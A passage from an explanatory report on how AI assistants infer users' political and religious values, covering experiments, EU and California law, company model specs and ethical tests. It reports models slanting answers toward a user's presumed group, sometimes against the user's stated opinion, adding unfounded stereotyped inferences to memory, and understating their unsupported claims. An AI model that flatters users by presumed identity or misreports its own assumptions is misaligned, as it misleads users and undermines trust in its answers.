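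A model received either the news item alone, or the item with a description of the user's political identity, an opinion in the user's own words, or both. The identities were nine groups from a Pew Research Center typology of Americans, ranging from the "Progressive Left" to "Faith and Flag Conservatives". Three language models judged each answer from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right), and the researchers calculated:

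shift = score with information about the user − score without it

All 13 models moved towards a group's side when the user was described as belonging to it, even though the user had expressed no opinion. Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-4.7 moved furthest, by up to 9 points to the right and 7 to the left. Mistral Small 3.2 moved least, and its shifts for different groups spanned only 4 points.

Stated opinions also moved most models, but not the same ones. The table shows the gap between the effects of right-leaning and left-leaning information. A negative gap means the model moved away from the user's view.

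| Model | Gap from the user's identity | Gap from the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Across the 13 models, the two gaps had a correlation of −0.76, so the models that reacted most to an identity tended to react least to an opinion. If a system puts a user in the wrong group, stating an opinion may have the least effect in the models where the group matters most.

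When a model had both kinds of information, it usually moved towards the user's opinion. The combined shift was smaller than the sum of the two separate shifts. The average shift was 5.4 to 6.4 points when the opinion was typical of the group and 3.9 to 5.0 points when it conflicted with the group's usual view.

In some of the conflicts, two models moved away from the opinion the user had stated. When a user described as a "Committed Conservative" expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi-K2.5 answered 6.9 points to the right of what it would have told a stranger, and GPT-OSS-120B answered 6.8 points to the right. Moving left would not have been ideal either, since that could be mere mirroring. A model that ignored the description and didn't flatter the user would have stayed near zero.

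Both cases are hard to interpret. Kimi-K2.5 also moved against users' opinions when it had no description, so part of its shift may be a general tendency to take the other side. GPT-OSS-120B was one of the three judges, so it helped score its own answers. The judges also agreed less when a model had both kinds of information. Correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.38 to 0.76, compared with at least 0.62 for identity alone. On a sample of 100 answers, the judges' average score correlated at 0.63 with human ratings.

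Some of the conflicts between a user's identity and stated opinion may not have been real, because GPT-4.1 did not always write the opinion it was supposed to. One text was supposed to argue the right-leaning side of a dispute about family leave in the voice of a left-wing user, but it ends by calling for paid leave as a right. If GPT-4.1 made the reverse mistake with conservative users, a model that moved right was following what the user said. The two cases suggest that an identity can outweigh a statement, but they don't show how often it does.

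The models were also given the user's identity, in a full paragraph about the group. For Faith and Flag Conservatives, the paragraph covered religion, preferred news channel and views on abortion and military strength. The models only had to infer what a member would think about the dilemma. This setup resembles a memory feature that has saved a guess as a fact. It provides weaker evidence of how a model would react to a name, although Karadal and Keküllüoğlu found that four stored opinions, with no party label, could change ChatGPT's suggestions on other subjects.

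Answers that followed an identity were harder to recognize as biased. The judges noted whether each answer treated one side as the only defensible one and whether it left out one side's facts:

| Information about the user | Only one side defensible | One side's facts missing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 9% |
| Identity | 30% | 20% |
| Opinion | 38% | 28% |
| Both | 49% | 39% |

When the models knew only a user's identity, their answers were less balanced than those they gave to a user they knew nothing about, but more balanced than those they gave to a user who had stated an opinion. Fu and colleagues conclude that this kind of bias is harder to detect, especially since a user who has expressed no preference may not be looking for it. They made it even harder to detect by instructing the models not to mention the user's identity. A company might give the same instruction to avoid awkward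 remarks, which would remove the clue a user needs in order to object.

Giving the assistant a fixed political character would not solve the problem. When Fu and colleagues assigned five of the models a persona, their starting positions changed, but information about the user moved them about as far as before.

### Guesses that stay in memory

Old guesses can also accumulate. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people and asked for things like a gift idea, a dating profile or a description of the person's apartment. Depending on the model, 24% to 31% of the claims about the person restated the facts. About a third were reasonable one-step inferences, and the rest, 41.6% on average, were stereotypes or had no basis. Describing an unseen apartment requires some invention, and a user who asked for a dating profile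 would read it and fix the mistakes.

A guess stored in memory is different because no one may ever read it. In a small follow-up, the models kept a profile of a user over eight rounds of conversation. Most added 5 to 15 inferred traits per round. The five that accumulated traits fastest removed only 0.4% to 5% of them, while two others replaced most of their earlier notes. The test had just two invented users, and the instructions told the models to preserve earlier traits, so it mainly shows what such instructions can lead to.

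A user could ask the assistant which of its notes are guesses. Sun and colleagues had models check their own claims and found that each could tell its sound claims from its unsound ones moderately well. But the models that flagged the fewest of their claims as unsupported tended to make the most unsupported claims, though this pattern is uncertain with only 12 models. An assistant's statement that it has assumed very little is therefore weak evidence that this is true.

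### Users who can't or won't say

Waiting for users to state their values would not always restore what they lose, because many can't or won't state them. The questionnaire in *Tailored to you* took a median of 26 minutes, and participants were paid for their time. Few users would spend that long, unpaid, to get advice about a savings account.

Even willing users may not describe themselves well. For *AI and My Values* (2026), people chatted casually with a chatbot called Day for several weeks, then spent two hours examining what a model had inferred about their values from those chats. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) reports that 20 participants compared a chart of their values based on their own answers to a standard questionnaire with one inferred by the model, and five preferred the model's chart.

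Those five may have recognized something the questionnaire missed, or they may have trusted the AI too readily. Thirteen of the 20 left convinced that AI can understand human values. Either way, people's statements are not always the best evidence of what they care about, and an assistant that relied only on those statements would serve some users worse.

This argument supports inferring users' values, but it gives little support for hiding the inference from them. The participants saw the model's chart and could reject it, as most of them in effect did by not preferring it. The argument also depends on why someone hasn't stated their values. A guess may help someone who has never put their values into words, but someone who avoids mentioning their religion has already decided how to present themselves, and a guess overrides that decision.

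### Questions that steer

Asking has problems too, because the wording of a question affects the answer. If the assistant asks the saver whether he wants to avoid interest, he may think of credit card debt and say yes. If it asks whether he wants his money to do no harm, almost anyone would agree. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, acknowledge that even professional surveys are sensitive to how specific a question is, and that people give answers they think will look good. A question can also reveal that the assistant has already profiled the user, for example if it asks about interest only when the user has a Muslim name.

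So a stated value depends partly on the question, and an assistant influences the user's thinking by asking. But an answer based on an unstated guess also steers the user. The user who received only the list of care homes was pushed harder than one who was asked, even clumsily, whether their mother might move in. Users can also see a question, so they can dispute its wording or decline to answer.

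### Whose outlook is the default?

As the savings case showed, an assistant that infers nothing still suits some people's values better than others'. Santurkar and colleagues argue that any response to a subjective question, including a refusal, expresses an opinion. To test this, they gave nine language models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys and compared the models' answers with those of the US public and of 60 groups within it.

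Their measure of agreement takes into account how far apart the answers are:

agreement = average over questions of [1 − distance / (number of options − 1)]

The distance is the smallest average number of steps that would turn one set of answers into the other. Suppose a question has four options, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and a group splits evenly between the first two. If a model always chose the first, half of its answers would have to move one step to match the group's, so its agreement would be 1 − 0.5/3, or 0.83. A model that always chose the last would score 0.17.

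On most topics, the models agreed with the American public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree about climate change. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the public than any model was. Models trained only on internet text were closest to moderates and people with low incomes. OpenAI's models with further training on human feedback were closer to liberals and to well-educated, well-paid people. All the models matched people over 65, widowed people and frequent churchgoers poorly. Santurkar and colleagues point out that almost none of the people who gave feedback to OpenAI were over 65.

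The models from 2023 are old, and they had to pick from a list, which made refusals rare. But the assistants in Timoneda's 2026 tests often declined to take sides on abortion, while all of them condemned Nazism. Someone had therefore decided, by design or through training, which questions have two respectable sides. A person who thinks abortion is murder, or a basic right, may not accept that abortion is one of them. So the claim that defaults are not neutral doesn't depend on the leanings of the older models.

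This shows that users would still lose something if assistants just stopped guessing their values. A churchgoing widow of 70 who got the default answers from one of those models got answers that reflected somebody else's outlook, and she probably didn't know it. She had no more chance to object than a user whose values the assistant had guessed.

A shared default has an advantage over a silent guess about each user's values, because outsiders can examine it. Santurkar and colleagues could measure the default because it was the same for everyone who asked. Newspapers and researchers can criticize such a default, and the company can change it for all users at once. If the answer varies with a guess about each user, outsiders have much more trouble finding out who gets which answer.

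Guessing the group correctly would not necessarily have helped the widow much either. Santurkar and colleagues also told the models which of 22 groups to answer for on 500 of the most divisive questions. Most models came closer to the group's real opinions, but the improvement was modest. It was also usually about the same for every group, so the groups a model had matched worst by default were still behind.

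## What do the law and companies' own rules allow?

European law restricts guesses about a person's religion or politics and usually requires explicit consent for them, but it hardly restricts guesses about other values, such as thrift. California lets companies make all these guesses and gives people a right to see many of them. AI companies' own rules go into more detail about what an assistant should do with a guess, but the companies can change these rules, and their models don't always follow them.

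### Religion and politics under the GDPR

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies to any information about an identifiable person. Article 9 prohibits processing data "revealing" someone's political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs, along with data about health, ethnicity, sexual orientation and a few other subjects. Processing includes collecting, consulting and using data, as well as storing it.

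The most relevant exception for an assistant is the user's explicit consent to that use of the data. Another exception covers facts that people have plainly made public themselves, but a private chat isn't public. The law firm Matheson points out in *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* that a company also needs a legal basis under Article 6, which applies to all personal data. A company can often rely on its "legitimate interests", such as improving its service, under Article 6 but not under Article 9.

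The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in 2022, in Case C-184/20, that Article 9 covers data that reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required an ethics commission to publish information about officials' private interests. One official objected to the online publication of his information, which included his spouse's name (Faegre Drinker, 2022). The Court held that publishing this information counted as processing sensitive data, because a spouse's name can indirectly disclose a person's sexual orientation.

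The law firm Wiggin reports that the Court rejected a reading of Article 9 that would distinguish between types of sensitive data. The article covers data "revealing" religion or politics but data "concerning" health or sexual orientation, and one could read "concerning" as requiring a closer link. Religion and politics are the easier case, since "revealing" suggests an inference. According to Pinsent Masons' *data attributes revealing sensitive personal data can be 'special category' data*, the question is whether someone could uncover the sensitive fact by comparison or deduction. Inferring a user's religion from a question about a first communion is a deduction of this kind.

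A spouse's name leaves little doubt about the fact it reveals, but a saver's name is much weaker evidence of religion. Two later rulings suggest that a guess can fall under Article 9 even if it is uncertain or wrong. In a 2023 case about Meta's use of data on the websites people visit, the Court held that the ban applies regardless of whether the revealed information is correct or the company was trying to obtain it. In 2024 it held that an online pharmacy's orders for medicines are health data even if the customer is only probably the person who will take them, but it did not set a minimum probability.

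Taken literally, these rulings could make almost any list of customers sensitive, because many names hint at religion. The saver lives in Britain, which kept Article 9 after leaving the EU but is not bound by these later rulings. Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, says an organization is processing special category data if it deliberately uses names to infer religion, however unsure the inference is. A bank may therefore keep the saver's name like any other, but it needs an exception under Article 9 if it builds an assistant that treats him as a probable Muslim. This test is harder to apply when a language model infers his religion as a by-product of predicting text, since nobody decided to infer it.

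Many values fall outside Article 9. Pacifism may count as a philosophical belief, which the article covers, but a guess that someone is thrifty or puts family duty before independence is probably ordinary personal data. The company whose assistant recommended a spare room to one user and care homes to another would not need explicit consent to guess which advice each would prefer. It would still need a basis under Article 6, and it would have to tell users about the processing and give them a copy of their data on request.

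### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to these rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. A leaked draft would have limited the protection of beliefs to data that reveals them directly. That would have undone the 2022 ruling, and a guess based on a name would no longer have had that protection. The Commission dropped this limit before publishing the proposal.

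The published version has a new exception for developing and operating AI systems. A company would have to take steps to avoid collecting sensitive data and remove any it found. If removal took disproportionate effort, the company would have to prevent the data from shaping the system's output or reaching other people. The exception suits a developer whose training data happens to mention people's religion. It would be little help to a company that wanted its assistant to guess users' religion and tailor answers to it, because the guess would shape the output.

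The proposal has no legal effect until the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopt it, and they can amend it first. Until then, Article 9 continues to cover data that reveals beliefs only indirectly.

### Faces, voices and text

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that categorize individuals by their biometric data to infer their political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, race, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. Biometric data, such as a facial image, is data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioral characteristics. The words in a message are not biometric data, so the ban doesn't apply to a model that infers beliefs from what people write.

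One example in the Commission's guidelines on the ban is a system that infers social media users' political orientation from their faces in photos they uploaded. A company that did this would break the law. If it guessed their politics from their posts instead, as Lee and colleagues did with GPT-4o, the GDPR would apply but this ban would not.

Voice assistants come closer to falling under the ban. If the model reads only a transcript of the user's speech, it again has only words to work from. But a system that analyzed the sound of users' voices to guess their religion could fall under the ban.

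The AI Act also prohibits manipulative techniques that seriously distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. That rule can apply to text, but an answer that only suggests an interest-free account is far from violating it.

### Advertising

Two other EU laws restrict the use of inferred beliefs to target advertisements. The Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from showing people ads based on profiling that uses special category data, even with their consent. A social network would break this rule if it showed a bank's ad for an interest-free account to users it had inferred were Muslim.

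The same rule would rarely apply to an assistant. The law defines an online platform as a service that stores information from its users and spreads it to the public, and an assistant in a private conversation does not do this. The rule also covers only paid promotion, so it would not apply to an assistant that recommended the same account without payment.

Regulation 2024/900, which has applied in full since October 2025, is stricter about political ads. Anyone who uses personal data to target these ads online must have collected the data from the person concerned and obtained their explicit consent to use it for political advertising. The regulation bans profiling with special category data altogether, so advertisers could not target political ads in the EU using political labels like those Facebook once gave its users.

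The regulation covers messages from political actors and messages designed to influence a vote, if they are normally paid for or are part of a campaign. It would not cover GPT-5.5's tendency to move towards users' views on abortion. The users in Timoneda's script were deciding how to vote, so the answers might have mattered more to them than an ad, but nobody had paid for the answers and they were not part of a campaign.

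### California

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so much depends on the states. The California Consumer Privacy Act treats inferences as personal information if a business draws them from other personal information to profile someone's preferences, characteristics, predispositions, behavior or attitudes, among other things. This definition describes value inference more directly than anything in the GDPR. It is not limited to religion and politics, so it would cover a stored note that a user puts family duty first.

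In 2022 California's attorney general concluded that people can ask a business for the inferences it holds about them, including those it generated itself. This right applies whether the business based the inferences on private information or public records. The business doesn't have to reveal trade secrets, such as the method it used.

The law gives people less control over whether a business makes the inference, because it generally doesn't require consent. People can ask a business to delete information it collected from them, but this arguably doesn't cover conclusions the business reached on its own. They can also limit the use of "sensitive" information, which includes religious and philosophical beliefs but not political opinions. Even then, the business may use the information in ways an average customer would reasonably expect as part of the service. The law applies only to for-profit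 businesses, mostly large ones.

To count as personal information, an inference must also help to create a profile, which a passing guess may not do. A 2024 amendment clarified that personal information can exist in abstract digital formats, including AI systems that can output it. A guess that exists only in a model's activations might therefore be personal information, but someone would still have to show that it helped to create a profile.

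### A note that reads "probably Catholic"

A user might ask an assistant what to give a niece for her first communion, and then ask for a dinner menu for a Friday in March. One assistant might save "probably Catholic" to its memory. Another might save nothing about this but suggest fish, because many Catholics avoid meat on Fridays in Lent. CDT's *How Advanced AI Systems Are Personalized* (2025) calls the first method long-term memory and the second model context. Either assistant might also tell the user its guess, for example to explain why it suggested fish.

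| Law | Storing the guess | Voicing it to the user | Acting on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 9 | Covered | Covered | Covered, but hard to prove if nothing is stored |
| AI Act's biometric ban | Not covered, since the guess comes from text | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU advertising rules | Not covered | Not covered | Covered only when it targets an ad |
| California | Covered if part of a profile | Required on request, if part of a profile | Users can limit some uses of religion |

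In the EU, the company with the note is in the weaker position. The note records a religion, so under the 2023 ruling Article 9 would cover it despite the word "probably", and even if it was wrong about the user. The company would need the user's explicit consent. Switching on a general memory feature is probably not enough, because consent has to be specific, and agreeing that an assistant can remember things is not clearly agreeing that it can infer the user's religion. The user could at least get a copy of the note and have it corrected or erased.

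Suggesting fish also uses personal data to act on a user's probable religion, so the second company may need consent too. But it has no note about religion for the user to find, so a request for their data would return the conversation and the menu, not the reason for the menu. Many people eat fish, so one menu wouldn't prove that religion made the difference. To show that, a regulator would have to repeat the menu request without mentioning the first communion and compare the answers.

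The second company may also be storing sensitive data. If it keeps the conversation, it has the question about the first communion, which may indirectly reveal the user's religion, just as the spouse's name revealed sexual orientation. Leaving out the label makes the data less convenient to use, but a newer model could still infer the user's religion from the old chat.

The difference between the two is larger in California. The note is an inference in a profile, and the user has a right to see it, while the fish menu probably involves no profile.

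### OpenAI's rules in 2025

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), a public document that sets out how its models should behave, gives each instruction one of five levels of authority. Nothing in a conversation can override the highest level, "root". The next three levels contain rules that OpenAI, developers and users can change, in that order. The lowest level, "guideline", consists of weak defaults.

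The difference between the two lowest levels matters most for value inference. Only an explicit request can override a user-level default, but a guideline can also be overridden implicitly, which the document says can happen through "contextual cues, background knowledge, or user history." For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to override the guideline against swearing. ChatGPT's inferences about a user may therefore change its answers without any instruction, but only where a guideline governs the answer. OpenAI promises that personalization will never override a principle above the guideline level.

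That promise covers ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products. OpenAI encourages developers who build on its models to follow it but doesn't require them to, so a bank's assistant built on the same model as ChatGPT could personalize more freely.

The 2025 version also bars content designed to manipulate the political views of particular demographic groups. This rule would prohibit writing a campaign message that exploits the fears of elderly Catholics. OpenAI's other rules on objectivity apply when an answer shifts towards a user's presumed politics without any intention to manipulate. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, the company also committed not to use its own hidden instructions to make ChatGPT less objective.

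### What changed in October 2026

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared it with the previous version and found that the company's basic commitments were unchanged and that guidelines could still be overridden implicitly. The main additions concern how a model should interpret what it knows about a user.

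In its announcement *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI wrote that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment where instructions don't address the situation. Models should serve what people value, and instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of that. This ranks what users ask for above what their names or histories suggest, but it doesn't rule out inferring values, and it gives models more reason to do so when a request leaves something open, as the question about savings does.

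A new section on context in OpenAI's Model Spec limits how models should infer and use information about users. According to Cornelißen's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a model should not use or mention information merely because it is available. It should not treat a single request as a lasting preference, and inferred preferences must never override explicit instructions of equal or higher authority. It should also distinguish between what users said and what it concluded. ChatGPT's old note "User likes Nirvana" would not meet this standard because it recorded a guess as a fact. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) adds that a model may not make unsupported claims about what it has stored, deleted or forgotten.

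The rules for political questions are firmer. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one because it thinks they would like to hear it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who once said they were a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision on how far judges should defer to government agencies. The good answer gives the arguments of both supporters and critics, while the bad one complains that the conservative majority has made it harder for agencies to do their jobs. A slanted answer would be no more justified if the model had only guessed the user's political allegiance.

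Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI allows a model helping someone compare job offers to use a priority they mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes the assumption visible and lets the user correct it. OpenAI restricts style less. It wants models to adapt their style to a user's language, culture and individual tastes, and it accepts context as evidence of those tastes. A model may therefore choose its tone partly by guessing from a user's culture, but the same guess should not change which political arguments it presents.

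In the example closest to the savings case, a user asks a model to order chicken pad Thai. The user hasn't mentioned a peanut allergy, but an order confirmation email from another restaurant does. The model should say what it noticed and ask whether to add a note to the order. OpenAI considers it a mistake to ignore the email or to tell the new restaurant about the allergy without asking. The evidence is weaker in the savings case because a name is not a statement by the user, and asking "Are you Muslim?" could be more awkward than asking about peanuts. Cornelißen reports that a model should state its assumption or ask when a matter is unclear or sensitive. A question about interest would satisfy that rule without mentioning religion.

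OpenAI also addresses the risk of revealing a fact or guess about a user to the wrong people. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who has told ChatGPT that she is pregnant and later wants to email her colleagues to ask them to change restaurants. The email should mention dietary restrictions but not the pregnancy. The same reasoning would apply to a user's religion, whether the user stated it or the model guessed it.

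Some of these rules will be hard to keep. Clubic quotes OpenAI's aim that users should never have to wonder whether they would have received a better answer without personalization, but users normally see only one answer. Models are also supposed to explain fully and accurately how they used context, but the reasons they give can be unreliable. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The example of the committed Democrat seems to be one of the obvious ones. A harder case would be a user who has asked only for three ways to improve the country and whose history leans to one side.

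OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests models against their developers' published rules, also reports significant gaps. Fu and colleagues tested models from before the revision. One of them, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, sometimes moved towards the views of a user's group and away from the opinion the user had stated. An assistant that did this today would be putting an inferred preference ahead of an explicit statement, which is close to what the new section forbids.

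### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic published the current version of its equivalent document, which it calls a constitution, in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on rules. Under the constitution, Claude should look beyond the literal request to a user's deeper goals and unstated standards, but should not assume too much about what the user "really" wants. If a request is truly ambiguous, Claude should ask.

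The constitution is clearest about demographic guesses when it discusses age. Claude should take account of signs that it may be talking with a minor, but should avoid unfounded assumptions about age based on indirect or inconclusive information. The same caution would seem to apply to guessing a user's religion from their name, which is also indirect and inconclusive evidence, though the constitution doesn't say so explicitly. On contested political questions, Claude should by default give balanced information and not share its own opinions. It must also not discriminate illegally against users based on protected characteristics, even if the business deploying it asks it to.

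Another passage is relevant to guesses that users never see. Anthropic writes that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. An assistant could easily explain why it added interest-free accounts to a saver's list, but it would find it harder to admit that it removed all the others because of the saver's name. This test applies more to voicing and acting on a guess than to storing it.

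In its shorter published guidelines for the Gemini app, Google says that responses should not make assumptions about a user's intent or judge their point of view. If someone asks for an opinion without sharing their own, Gemini should offer a range of views. These guidelines concern what Gemini writes, so they would allow it to infer a user's politics without stating the inference. Google goes a little further for Personal Intelligence, where it aims to avoid making proactive assumptions about sensitive data.

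Users generally can't sue a company just because its model broke one of these rules. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a false public promise about personal data can count as deception. The commission would find it easier to enforce a specific promise, such as one not to save sensitive facts without being asked, than a description of how a company hopes its models will behave.

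## Which inferences about a user's values are legitimate?

An inference about a user's values is easiest to defend when it comes from something the user said or did, and when the answer would still be useful if the inference were wrong. Scholars have proposed several general tests for inferences about people. Under most of them, an assistant could plan meals around a user's earlier requests but could not slant a political answer because of where someone lives. The saver with the Muslim name is a harder case, because the legitimacy of the inference depends largely on what the assistant does with it and whether it tells him.

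Three cases help compare the tests. In the savings case, an assistant adds a line about interest-free accounts because of the user's name. In the abortion case, a user in Texas asks whether abortion should be legal. The assistant guesses from the location that the user opposes abortion, so it plays down the arguments for legal abortion that it gives users elsewhere. In the diet case, a user who asked for pork-free recipes several times last month now asks for a week of dinners, and the assistant leaves out pork.

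### Making companies justify their inferences

European data protection law gives people some control over the data companies collect about them, but very little over the conclusions companies draw from it. Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019) therefore call inferences "economy class" personal data in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*. They propose a new right that would cover inferences that invade someone's privacy or damage their reputation. It would also cover hard-to-verify inferences, such as predictions and opinions, when companies use them for important decisions like whether to grant a loan.

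Before using such an inference on a large scale, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and whether the data and methods are reliable. Wachter and Mittelstadt also want companies to tell people when they rely on known proxies for sensitive traits. They cite a former German credit-scoring law that barred lenders from basing a prediction solely on someone's address.

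A name is a known proxy for religion, so in the savings case a company would probably have to justify using it and tell users about it. The company could easily show that religion is relevant to a question about savings. The name is weak evidence, but Wachter and Mittelstadt would weigh the damage to privacy against the expected benefit, and one extra line does little damage. The company would struggle to justify a list that left out every other account on the same evidence.

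The softened answer about abortion fails on relevance. A user's location determines which abortion laws apply to them, but it doesn't make any argument about abortion stronger or weaker, so a more accurate guess would not justify softening the answer. This kind of inference predates AI assistants. *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2018), an Oxford Internet Institute summary of the proposal, mentions third parties that used Facebook data to infer people's stances on abortion.

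In the diet case, a guess that someone avoids pork may not be sensitive enough for the right to apply. A guess that they are Muslim or Jewish would be, but the assistant doesn't need to know why the user avoids pork to plan dinners without it.

Jin and colleagues base their test on three schools of moral philosophy. They ask whether the adapted answer does more good than the ordinary one, and for whom; whether using the inferred trait breaks a law; and whether people would accept the practice after discussing it, with users informed and asked for consent. The extra line about savings would probably do good, but a company that added it without telling anyone why would not meet the consent requirement.

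Jin and colleagues also consider it a failure if a model doesn't adapt when it should. By that standard, ignoring last month's requests and suggesting pork chops would need justification too. But they don't say how to decide when their questions lead to conflicting answers, and they recommend judging each case separately until the community agrees on guidelines.

### Where the information came from

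Even a relevant and reliable inference can use information in a setting where that information doesn't belong. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, contextual integrity, addresses this problem. In an early statement of the theory, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she argued that people should gather and pass on information only in ways that fit the norms of the setting. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, which criticizes the theory, describes it as perhaps the dominant theory of privacy among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science.

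*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes a complete norm as one that specifies who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and on what condition it is shared. For example, patients tell doctors about their symptoms in confidence. If a doctor told a patient's employer, the subject and type of information would stay the same, but sharing it with this new recipient would break the norm.

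A broken norm is a reason for concern, but whether the breach is justified also depends on the interests of the people affected, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. Patients who fear that their information will leak may lie to their doctors or stay away, which defeats the purpose of medicine. But medicine also aims to prevent disease, which can justify reporting an infection to public health officials against the patient's wishes.

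Nissenbaum applies the theory to inferences through the case of Target, a retailer that used customers' purchases to work out who was pregnant. Customers had accepted that the store knew what they bought. Nissenbaum argues that this didn't entitle the store to handle information about a pregnancy under the same norms as information about toiletry and vitamin purchases, and that what the purchase data reveals may even justify restricting it. She also argues that labels data brokers invent for marketing, such as "Bible lifestyle", can affect how companies treat people even if they don't match any natural category.

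In the savings case, people give a bank or an assistant their name to identify themselves, and they mention their religion only if they choose to. An assistant that infers their religion from their name takes that choice away from them. But financial advice is meant to find a suitable account, and the extra line helps do that, so the theory could still allow the line on balance.

The abortion case is worse on both counts. The user has not shared a political opinion, and an assistant that filters arguments to match a presumed one works against the purpose of political discussion. The diet case raises little concern, because the user gave the information to the same assistant for the same purpose. It would raise more concern if the assistant had learned about the diet from an email to a doctor. Some participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study objected to this kind of shift, in which information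 from one part of life turns up in another.

The theory is hard to apply to general-purpose assistants because it depends on separate settings with established norms. A user may ask about a rash, a mortgage and a quarrel with a brother in one conversation, and it is unclear whether the norms of medicine, banking or friendship apply to what the assistant remembers. A model might also adjust its answers to a user without representing any category as definite as "Muslim". Nissenbaum acknowledges that machine learning can single people out for different treatment without using any concept, which leaves no clear type of information for a norm to cover.

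### People who don't fit the rule

Cen and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* that a decision-maker should not assume a rule suits a particular person just because it works well on average. The more harm a decision could do, the more confident the decision-maker must be that the person is not an exception. One precedent they cite is a 1976 US Supreme Court ruling that rejected mandatory death sentences and required courts to consider the individual offender and the circumstances of the crime.

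Considering more facts about the person usually helps, but it can't remove all uncertainty. Some uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and some from things nobody can know yet. Cen and Raghavan imagine someone deciding whether to confine a newborn for life because the child is predicted to commit murder. Even a prediction that used every available fact could not justify this. More detail can also make a prediction worse. For example, a patient with a detailed medical history resembles fewer earlier patients, leaving fewer cases to base the prediction on.

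They also point out that a prediction about a college applicant holds the applicant responsible for the performance of similar students. Similarly, an assistant that guesses from the saver's name holds him to the choices of other people with similar names. A decision can violate the right even when it is correct. If a judge sentenced people by flipping a coin, some would get the correct sentence, but the method would still be unacceptable.

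Cen and Raghavan require only cursory consideration when a decision can do little harm. An assistant could therefore add a line about interest-free accounts or leave pork out of a meal plan without much thought. It would need much better evidence than the user's name to remove the other savings accounts from its answer.

Their test is least helpful with abortion, because one softened answer does a single user little measurable harm. The harm is greater if the user keeps getting such answers. Cen and Raghavan stress that a popular hiring algorithm can pass over the same applicant at one employer after another, whereas human employers don't all make the same mistakes. A liberal in Texas who got a slanted answer to every political question would have a similar complaint.

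The scholars who proposed these tests did not discuss the three cases, so the verdicts in the table are applications of their ideas.

| Test | Savings | Abortion | Diet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to reasonable inferences | Allowed if the company can justify it and tells users | Forbidden, because location is irrelevant to the arguments | Allowed, but inferring a religion would need justification |
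| Contextual integrity | Breaks a norm, but may serve the purpose of the advice | Forbidden | Allowed if the information came from requests about food |
| Jin and colleagues' questions | Probably useful, but users should know and consent | Hard to defend, even if it pleases the user | Allowed if users know that the assistant remembers |
| Right to be an exception | Allowed on weak evidence | Unclear for one answer, worse if repeated | Allowed |

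### Guess, ask or cover both possibilities

These tests help to decide whether an assistant may guess, but it could also ask. A simple calculation, with invented figures for illustration, shows when guessing is the better choice. Let *p* be the probability that the guess is right, *g* what the user gains from an answer that fits, *l* what they lose from one that doesn't, and *c* the cost to them of being asked. If asking always leads to an answer that fits, the two options are worth:

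guessing: p × g − (1 − p) × l

asking: g − c

Guessing is therefore better only when:

c > (1 − p) × (g + l)

Suppose the assistant would act on its guess by listing only interest-free accounts. Let *p* be 0.54, as in the earlier example of a name, and let *g* be 10, *l* be 5 and *c* be 1. Guessing is then worth 3.1 and asking is worth 9. Guessing would be the better choice only if *c*, the burden of the question on the user, were more than 6.9. With *c* at 1, the assistant would have to be more than 93% sure of its guess.

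The assistant can also give one answer that covers both possibilities. Jin and colleagues give the example of a model that answers the question about the color of a football by describing both an American football and a soccer ball. In the savings case, the assistant would list the ordinary accounts and add a line about interest-free ones. If reading that line lowers the answer's value to the user by 0.5, this option is worth 9.5, which is better than guessing or asking. Covering both possibilities is better than asking whenever the extra text is less trouble to read than a question is to answer.

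In the diet case, by contrast, the assistant should guess, because the evidence is better and less is at stake. With *p* at 0.9, *g* at 2, *l* at 1 and *c* at 1, guessing is worth 1.7 and asking is worth 1. The assistant should plan the dinners without pork, and it could tell the user that it has done so. But if it were guessing that the user had no peanut allergy, and the loss from a wrong guess were 1,000, guessing would be worth about −8 even at 99% confidence, so it should ask.

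### What the calculation leaves out

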